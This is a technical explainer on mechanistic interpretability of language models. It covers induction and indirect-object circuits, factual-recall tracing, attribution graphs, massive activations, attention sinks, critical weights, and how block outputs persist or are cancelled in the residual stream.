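Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A model can predict "Sally" with two attention heads in different layers, as Elhage and colleagues explain:

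1. At the first "Sally", the earlier head attends to the previous token, "Aunt", and adds a vector that records it.
2. At the second "Aunt", the later head (the induction head) computes a query from the current token.
3. The query matches the key at "Sally", because that key now includes the record of "Aunt". The induction head therefore attends to "Sally".
4. It copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises that token's logit.

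The induction head cannot do this alone. As *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains, a head computes each attention score from just two positions, and the residual stream at "Sally" contains no information about the preceding token until an earlier head adds it.

If a researcher removes the earlier head, the score for "Sally" loses the term that came from the record of "Aunt". Suppose this term adds 6 to the score, and all ten positions in the text would otherwise score 0. Removing the earlier head then cuts the attention on "Sally" from 98% to 10%, the same as every other position. The induction head now mostly copies the wrong tokens, although its own weights have not changed. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head without a match instead attends to the first token and does nothing.

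The claim that induction heads are "totally reliant" on an earlier previous-token head rests mainly on the weights and attention patterns of a two-layer model. Others have since removed previous-token heads from larger models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A appears again at the end. Zeroing the previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to 0% in OLMo 1B. Accuracy was already low before the heads were zeroed, and it doesn't show where the induction heads attended. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, ablating previous-token heads in Gemma-2 9B almost completely returned the model to ordinary addition on an off-by-one addition task.

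*Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to test how earlier heads affect GPT-2 small's answer through the keys of its induction heads alone. It found a clear effect from two heads, head 2 of layer 2 and head 11 of layer 4, which both attend mainly to the previous token. Wang later identified the layer 4 head from the weights alone. Of all the heads that could write to the keys of the model's five induction heads, it had the strongest coupling to each one.

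The two heads can be in adjacent layers. In Pythia 1B, Xu identifies a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4. The earlier head can also be late in the network, since several of the previous-token heads in Gemma-2 9B are in layers 29 to 38.

The two-head account is also incomplete. After publication, Elhage and colleagues fixed a software error that had hidden some connections in their two-layer model. They then found that two of its induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the earlier path-patching result, in which the standard routes explained only part of the induction heads' effect. Wang reports that the five induction heads in GPT-2 small account for 60.8% of the model's ability to copy random sequences, while the group of thirty heads that contains them accounts for 94.7%.

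Wang also looked for the directions in the stream that induction depends on. Deleting two chosen directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding removed 92.3% of GPT-2 small's copying ability, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. The chosen directions also carry other information, and deleting them raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8.

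### The indirect-object circuit

The task with names ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to") involves a longer chain. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" by detecting that "John" appears twice and steering attention away from that name. These are the main heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0, so that 3.0 is the first head of layer 3:

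| Type of head | Heads | Position where they act | Token they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |

The duplicate-token and induction heads add information at the second "John" about where the first "John" was. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the final position, where it enters the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to.

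The researchers found the chain by path patching backwards from the output, using altered prompts with three unrelated names:

- When the receiver was the final residual stream, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest drops in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name.
- When the receiver was the name movers' queries, the four S-inhibition heads had the largest effect. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
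- When the receiver was the S-inhibition heads' values, the important senders were duplicate-token and induction heads.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, the researchers replaced the heads' output with output from prompts that had different names, different name positions, or both. In the intact model, the logit difference averaged 3.55, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

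| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both kinds of information reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than the name: reversing the position alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name alone lowers it by 1.78. The two effects roughly add up. With +1 for original information, −1 for reversed information and 0 for an unrelated name, the results follow

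    logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

with an average error of 7% of the intact value.

The position information comes from earlier layers. Replacing the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output that indicated a different position caused at least 88% of the drop seen for the S-inhibition heads. Replacing it with output from a prompt that repeated a different name in the same position caused less than 8%. A record of where a word occurred, written as early as layer 0, can therefore change which word a head in layer 9 or 10 copies. The narrow signals that *Talking Heads* examined follow one of these paths, from head 3.0 to 7.9 and then to 9.9.

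The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, it did so on only 0.4%. (The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.)

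The list of heads is incomplete. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backups that take over when the name movers are missing. With all other heads mean-ablated, it reached 87% of the intact model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backups and the heads that lower the correct answer's logit, came even closer to the intact model.

A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by about the same amount. This held approximately for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for sets where the two would differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They usually could not explain what the heads in these sets had in common.

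The circuit also leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Some of the connections between heads may therefore run through MLP blocks, which path patching did not freeze.

The head numbers also apply to only one trained model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random starts to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. In a companion study, Xu found that different model families use different main attention patterns for the same tasks, including the task with names.

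### Factual recall

In the third case, the writers are MLP blocks. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives "Seattle" a high probability.
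3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The states with a strong effect were those at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and those at the last token of the sentence in late layers. This suggests that the model collects information about the Space Needle at the last token of its name, then moves that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the prediction.

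To find the blocks responsible, the researchers restored a state at the last subject token while holding the later MLP blocks at that position to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring an early state now had much less effect, while restoring a later one still worked. Holding the attention blocks' outputs fixed instead did not produce the same pattern. The early states therefore mattered mainly because later MLP blocks at the same position used them. By the middle layers, the MLP blocks had already added what the prediction needed, so fixing the outputs of the remaining ones had less effect.

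Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information about a sentence's subject reaches the final position. They found that the residual stream at the last subject token comes to encode many of the subject's attributes, including ones the sentence does not ask about. Removing early MLP outputs sharply reduced this encoding. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject, a few neighbouring layers at a time, hurt predictions most in later layers. Information from the rest of the sentence reached the final position in earlier layers. In many cases, late attention heads extracted the requested attribute from the subject's representation.

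These experiments explain how removing an early MLP block can change the output of a late attention block at another token. The late head still attends to "Needle", but it no longer copies the right information from there. This is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' measurements, in which early layers had large total effects but tiny direct effects.

The evidence for facts is less specific than the evidence for names. Meng and colleagues often restored MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single one had little effect. They therefore located a range of layers and a token position, but could not trace a fact to a single block. The noise they added can also put the model off-distribution.

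### Edges between features

The three cases required researchers to choose a task and test blocks or heads by hand. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a more general method that traces individual features on a single prompt. They train a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are mostly inactive on any given token and are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

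    reconstructed MLP output in layer l = sum over k ≤ l of f_k · D_(k→l)

Here f_k lists how active the features in layer k are, and D_(k→l) contains the vectors that they write to layer l.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph for the prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the intact run, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge between two features is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight that sums the paths through skip connections and the frozen attention heads. A single edge can therefore connect two features many layers apart.

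For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph contained two main routes, one from "plays" and "sport" that supported sports in general, and one from Jordan's name that supported basketball. Some features for Michael Jordan also had direct edges to "basketball" that passed through attention heads but no further MLP blocks, much like the late attention step in factual recall.

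The graph was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in the model. Suppressing either the features for Jordan or those for "sport" greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. This supports the claim of two parallel routes. It is weaker evidence for individual edges, because the researchers changed many features at once and usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

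**Long edges may represent chains of short ones.** On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that write to only one layer produced a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated one another in successive layers. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, removing a block in the middle could break a connection that the graph shows as direct.

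**Graphs that freeze attention omit the crucial step in some circuits.** For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It did not show that the head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, the dependency that makes an induction circuit work. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to also explain attention patterns.

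**Part of the computation is missing.** When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For a single graph, the researchers add an error term wherever the reconstruction is wrong, which makes the output match exactly, but error terms can't be traced back any further. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports that features rather than errors supplied about 95% of the input to important nodes in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. A stricter score, which rewards only complete explanations, was about 0.8.

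Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablations. For pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The graphs were least reliable over long distances. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes in the residual stream pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but errors accumulated over later layers and the predicted size of the change could become badly wrong. Researchers can therefore use a graph to choose which distant features to test, but not to reliably predict how large an effect removing one will have.

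Some researchers avoid the substitute model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of substitute. Using neurons removes the reconstruction error, but the researchers trace circuits with gradients, which only estimate an ablation's effect.

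A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why such estimates need testing. Two features were both active on "green" and supported similar tokens. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature connected mainly to later features for colour codes in software. When they asked about the hex code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

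The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.446 when given the texts that activated each feature and the tokens the feature supported, and 0.355 when also given the later features each one connected to.

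## Why does removing some early blocks disrupt almost everything after them?

In many language models, an early MLP block writes a few enormous values into the residual stream at the first token. These values are almost the same for every text, but attention heads throughout the rest of the network depend on them, so removing the block can change nearly every later layer and leave the model unable to produce sensible text.

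### A few enormous values

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations. By its rough definition, a value in the stream is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short text, the stream in the middle of Llama 2 7B holds about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. In one measurement, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values always occupy the same two entries of the stream, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

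*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP block of the second layer produces them. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries, so the skip connections carry the massive activations forward almost unchanged. The MLP block of layer 31 then cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they also appear in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

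The MLP blocks of these models can produce such large values because each neuron multiplies two readings of the input together. If both readings respond to the same direction s, the product grows with the square of the input along s. For an entry k of the stream that receives a massive value, the block's output is roughly

    output_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input and λ_k is a large constant. An input that extends 10 units along s therefore produces 100 times the output of one that extends 1 unit. The affected entries share nearly the same s, so they all become massive together, in nearly fixed proportions.

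The first token triggers this reliably because it can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, which turns its vector towards s. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in the text, because many early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

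### How normalisation makes the first token constant

Suppose the stream has four entries, and the first tokens of two texts have the streams (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1000, 500, −1, 4), which differ only in their last two entries. RMSNorm divides both vectors by about 559, which gives (1.79, 0.89, 0.01, 0.00) and (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.01). Later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector for both texts. Without the massive values 1000 and 500, they would receive (0, 0, 1.66, −1.11) and (0, 0, −0.49, 1.94), which point in quite different directions.

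In Qwen3-4B, the massive values appear in layer 7. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that from that layer on, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks. The first token itself varied between inputs, because the model has no special token to mark the beginning of a text.

### Attention sinks

The constant vector gives later heads a fixed key to attend to. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even if no token holds anything the head should copy. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink. The value vector there is often close to zero, so the head adds little to the stream. Induction heads without a match do the same, as described in the previous section.

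Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is zero, and 10% to other tokens. If removing the early MLP block reduces the first token's weight to almost nothing, the weights on the other tokens grow tenfold, and the head adds ten times as much of what it copies from them. Every later token can attend to the first one, so this can happen at every position and in many layers at once.

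A sink can also add a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that heads copied nearly the same vector from tokens with massive activations to every position, much like adding a fixed bias.

Removing the massive activations also weakens the attention sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a single entry of the first token's stream just before an early MLP block in Llama 3.2 1B. The entry is normally 8.81, and the first token then receives 89% of the attention in the next layer. This share stayed about the same when the entry was set to any tested value of −2.5 or higher. At −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46%. Because the first token still received so much attention without them, massive activations account for only part of the sink in this layer.

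### Removing one block's output at one token

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connected sinks to another pattern. In the middle layers of many models, the vectors of all tokens together appear to collapse onto very few directions, which researchers call a compression valley. To measure this, they stack the tokens' stream vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values, σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which describe how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

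    p_j = σ_j² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...)
    entropy = − sum over j of p_j · log p_j

The entropy is zero if all vectors lie along one line, and higher if they spread evenly over many directions. The researchers proved that one very long vector is enough to make the entropy small. Suppose the first token's vector in a 1,000-token text has length 1,000 and each of the others has length 1. Its squared length is 1,000,000, against 999 for all the others combined, so at least 99.9% of the total lies along one direction. The entropy is low even if the other 999 vectors are as varied as before, so a compression valley alone is not evidence that the model has discarded information about them.

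To test the connection, the researchers removed the output of the first layer's MLP block in Llama 3 8B, but only at the token that marks the beginning of the text. The attention block's output stayed in place, as did the MLP block's output at every other token. The effects lasted through the network:

| | Intact | MLP output removed at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the middle layers | about 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
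| Share of heads with a sink at the first token | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first token's vector | at least 100 times that of other tokens | within twice that of other tokens |

A head counted as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. The experiment measured attention and the geometry of the stream, which show how widely the removal changes later computation. It did not measure prediction quality, so the results don't establish how much harm the removal does.

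Some models build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing any single stage only partly reduced the compression. To eliminate it, the researchers had to remove the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and those of layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M.

There are other exceptions. In some models, sinks persisted after the compression disappeared. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors at every token and creates the contrast by shortening every vector except the first. The GPT OSS models give each head a built-in way to attend to nothing, but still develop massive activations and sinks at the first token. The researchers suspect this is because the built-in option cannot supply a constant vector.

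Massive activations also cannot explain all the long-range effects of early layers. Only one or a few blocks write these activations, but Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers throughout the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affected later layers.

### Single weights and small groups of neurons

Removing a single weight can destroy a model's performance. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such a weight in the output matrix of an early MLP block in Llama 7B. The paper measures the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

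Setting this weight to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

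Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so the weight helps to create it. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test at the published locations in five models. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity became too large to compute when they removed one weight from Mistral-7B or three from Llama 3 8B. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights instead, with almost no effect. This shows that size is a poor way to find critical weights, but those models may still have some elsewhere.

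In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for small sets of neurons whose joint removal is catastrophic. The sets they found contained 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in the output matrices of MLP blocks near the beginning and end of the network. Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B, and from 10.23 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, zeroing random neurons raised perplexity only gradually and modestly, even with 1,000 zeroed at once.

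The damage can depend on removing a whole set of neurons together. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing four neurons one at a time raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5. Zeroing any three together kept it below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The four separate increases add up to less than 2, so single ablations would not reveal the large jump.

A model can also fail when most of the damage is in its last layers, where few later blocks remain to be disrupted. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked weights by multiplying each one by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Zeroing about 1,500 of the weights this method selected in Llama 3.2 3B, or one in two million, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on most of the tasks they tried. Equally large sets chosen by weight or gradient alone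 did less harm. Most of the weights selected by the combined method were in the last layers.

### Information or a constant?

An early block could be essential because it supplies information about the text or because it supplies a constant that later blocks need. Mean ablation can distinguish these explanations because it replaces the massive values with their average, which keeps the constant but removes any information carried by how the values vary with the text.

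Sun, Chen and colleagues altered the massive values in Llama 2 7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The massive values hardly vary; the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

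Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the test to 18 models, one of which had no massive activations. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
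| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In all five models, the exact values carry almost no useful information about the text. But the models differ greatly in how much they depend on the constant, and Falcon-2-11B and Phi-4 perform nearly as well without it. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models would fail. Values that appear abruptly, stay level and then vanish abruptly tended to matter more, but there were exceptions.

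For the models that fail, setting these values to zero (zero ablation) is disruptive, but replacing them with their averages (mean ablation) has little effect. The model therefore depends on the values being present, but not on any information they carry about the text.

This test replaces only a few values, while the block that writes them also writes to other entries and at other tokens. Yu and colleagues did the reverse on Llama 7B, removing the critical weight and restoring only the massive activation. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. The weight affects the same entry of the stream at every token, so some of the remaining damage may come from the other tokens.

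A block can supply both a constant and information. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small may do both, since it ranked highest for factual recall in *Beyond Importance* even under mean ablation.

The constant can appear at every token, not only the first. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. One entry of its activations is high at every position, like a learned bias. Removing that entry made the model repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt. Removing the largest entry in Llama 3.1 8B slightly lowered its accuracy on a small set of maths problems.

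### Models trained without sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to find out whether language models need massive activations or sinks at all. The sink ratio below is roughly the share of heads that use a sink:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
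| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current stream, so the model can reduce that output without a sink. A fixed gate, which does not depend on the text, left the sink ratio at 41.3%. This supports the idea that sinks are a way to switch heads off when their output would not help.

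In the last row, the model has few sinks but larger massive activations than usual. Sinks are common in the second and third rows, where the largest activations are much smaller. Neither phenomenon requires the other, although removing massive activations from a trained model can also remove its sinks. The researchers suggest that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones, which would explain why sinks become rare when training leaves out the early positions.

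Perplexity was about the same in all five models, so training can produce an equally good model with hardly any sinks. A model that already has sinks can still depend on them, because the weights in its later layers were trained with the constant in place. If dependence on that constant causes the collapse, removing an early MLP block should do much less damage in the model with gated heads than in the standard one.

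## How long does a block's output survive in the residual stream?

Skip connections carry a block's output forward unchanged, so it should stay in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B, for example, last almost unchanged from the second layer to layer 31. Most outputs fade sooner. Later blocks often write part of the opposite vector (cancellation). Even an output that no block cancels makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks read, because the stream around it grows (dilution).

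### Dilution

Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. The squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream has length √L. (*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same result for independent random vectors.) Each vector is still there at full length, but normalisation divides it by √L:

| Layers so far | Length of the stream | Size of each vector after normalisation |
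|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

A new vector also has less influence when the stream is longer. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. A late layer therefore has to write a longer vector to have as much influence as an early layer.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, give two reasons why late layers have difficulty producing outputs long enough to match the growing stream. A block's input is normalised, so a longer output requires larger weights, and most developers train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The block also has no information about the stream's length at a particular token, so it can match that length only on average. In their experiments, the stream in standard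 models became up to 120 times as long as in a design that controls its length.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, the norm increases almost fivefold. If later blocks don't change a vector written at layer 5, its size relative to the stream therefore falls to about a fifth of its original value, halving roughly every 16 layers.

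Much of this growth seems to be built into the weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads copy grew with depth at the same rate as the attention blocks' outputs. When the researchers fed random inputs of a fixed size into the MLP blocks, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 also grew at the expected rate. They could not fully explain how the MLP weights produce this growth.

They favour the explanation that models learn such growth because normalisation makes it difficult to cancel old information. To erase the first entry of the streams (3, 4) and (6, 8), a block would have to add −3 to one and −6 to the other, but it receives the same normalised input in both cases. It is easier to write new information with a slightly longer vector, which makes the old information smaller by comparison. If a later layer needs some of the old information, other blocks could amplify it.

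This explanation doesn't fit some other models, in which the residual stream's norm decreased over part of the network. This suggests that blocks can learn to predict the norm. Predicting it should be easiest at the first token, where the stream is nearly the same for every text. This may be why layer 31 of Llama 2 7B can cancel the massive activations so precisely.

Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it entered. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The 8B and 405B models showed a similar pattern. In Qwen 3, the ratio stayed higher in late layers, and in the 32B model it was higher there than in early layers.

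Small late contributions also dilute earlier ones less. A contribution at a right angle to the stream lengthens the stream by about 4.4% if it is 30% as long, but by only 0.5% if it is 10% as long. In a model whose late contributions are small, an early vector that reaches the second half may therefore keep most of its remaining share of the stream, unless later contributions point along the stream and lengthen it faster.

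In another experiment, researchers tested how much blocks depend on old outputs by letting each block of GPT-2 XL read only a window of the most recent ones. The loss was almost 9 with the narrowest window and approached its normal value of 3.14 as the window widened, improving most steeply between window sizes of 10 and 25. Old outputs therefore matter less than recent ones, but the result is hard to interpret. Blocks near the start have few earlier outputs to read, so widening the window soon stops affecting them. A narrow window can also exclude a vector but include the later output that cancels it, which leaves a negative copy of the missing vector in the stream.

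### An early head whose output disappears

In 2023, researchers found a clear case of cancellation in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. They followed the output b of one attention head in the first layer by calculating

    projection ratio = (x · b) / (b · b)

where x is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains all of b, and 0 if nothing remains along that direction.

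Across 300 texts, the ratio was typically close to 1 until the end of the second layer. After the third layer's attention block, it was close to 0. Six heads in that block wrote in the direction opposite to b and together removed about 90% of it. To check that these heads were responding to b, the researchers subtracted b from the input to the heads' values and left their attention patterns unchanged. The heads then mostly stopped cancelling b.

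Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models might clear the stream in this way to free space for new information. The experiment shows that the model clears the stream, but not whether later blocks used the freed space.

Cancellation can make direct logit attribution misleading. For the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction was "State", and the early head had a substantial attribution score. But the score stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so the head was very unlikely to be helping with this prediction. Its output vector happened to align with certain tokens in the unembedding, and the third-layer heads removed most of that vector before it reached the unembedding.

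Those heads had scores of the opposite sign. Across about 30,000 token positions, the correlation between the early head's score and their combined score was only −0.16, probably because those heads also compute unrelated things. For only the part of their output computed from b, the correlation was −0.72.

The early head's score leaves out its opposing indirect effect through later heads. If the head adds 2 to a logit and causes later heads to subtract 1.8, its score is 2, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. This problem is separate from the error that Baroni and colleagues measured, which comes from keeping the normalisation divisor fixed.

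### Vectors that researchers add

Researchers can also test persistence by adding a vector to the stream. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector v was added at one layer, the difference between the altered and normal streams, measured along v, shrank exponentially over the following layers. Dilution cannot explain this, because the streams were measured before normalisation, so later blocks must have written output that opposed v. The altered stream also turned back towards the direction of the normal one, but dilution alone could produce that.

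How much of a vector survives depends on where it enters the residual stream. In a 12-layer model, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the unembedding. A vector written in the last third kept up to eight tenths, although the fraction fell in the top layer.

Information can remain in the residual stream after later layers erase the vector that first carried it. According to Oskin, the bottom two layers erase the input token from its original directions and store it in others. Above those layers, the model used only about a quarter of the stream's width. Even a random direction could carry a signal between two components that Oskin had installed in different layers.

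### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

When Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the existing stream, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B wrote partly against the stream, and layers in the second half wrote partly along it. Writing against the stream doesn't always shorten it. If a contribution is 30% as long as the stream and has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with it, the stream still grows by about 1.5%. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

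*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of every pair of layers, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. This shows which earlier layer a contribution opposes, which a comparison with the whole stream can't do. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to oppose the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned.

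The five families were Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. The researchers suggest that dropout, which both designs include, may be the reason, but they did not test this.

A similarity of −0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a stream with thousands of dimensions. For random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the similarity is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real contributions occupy fewer dimensions, so the researchers also compared adjacent layers at different tokens, where one could not be responding to the other. The average similarity was almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. They counted a correction whenever the similarity at a token was below −0.1, which is about three of these standard deviations below zero.

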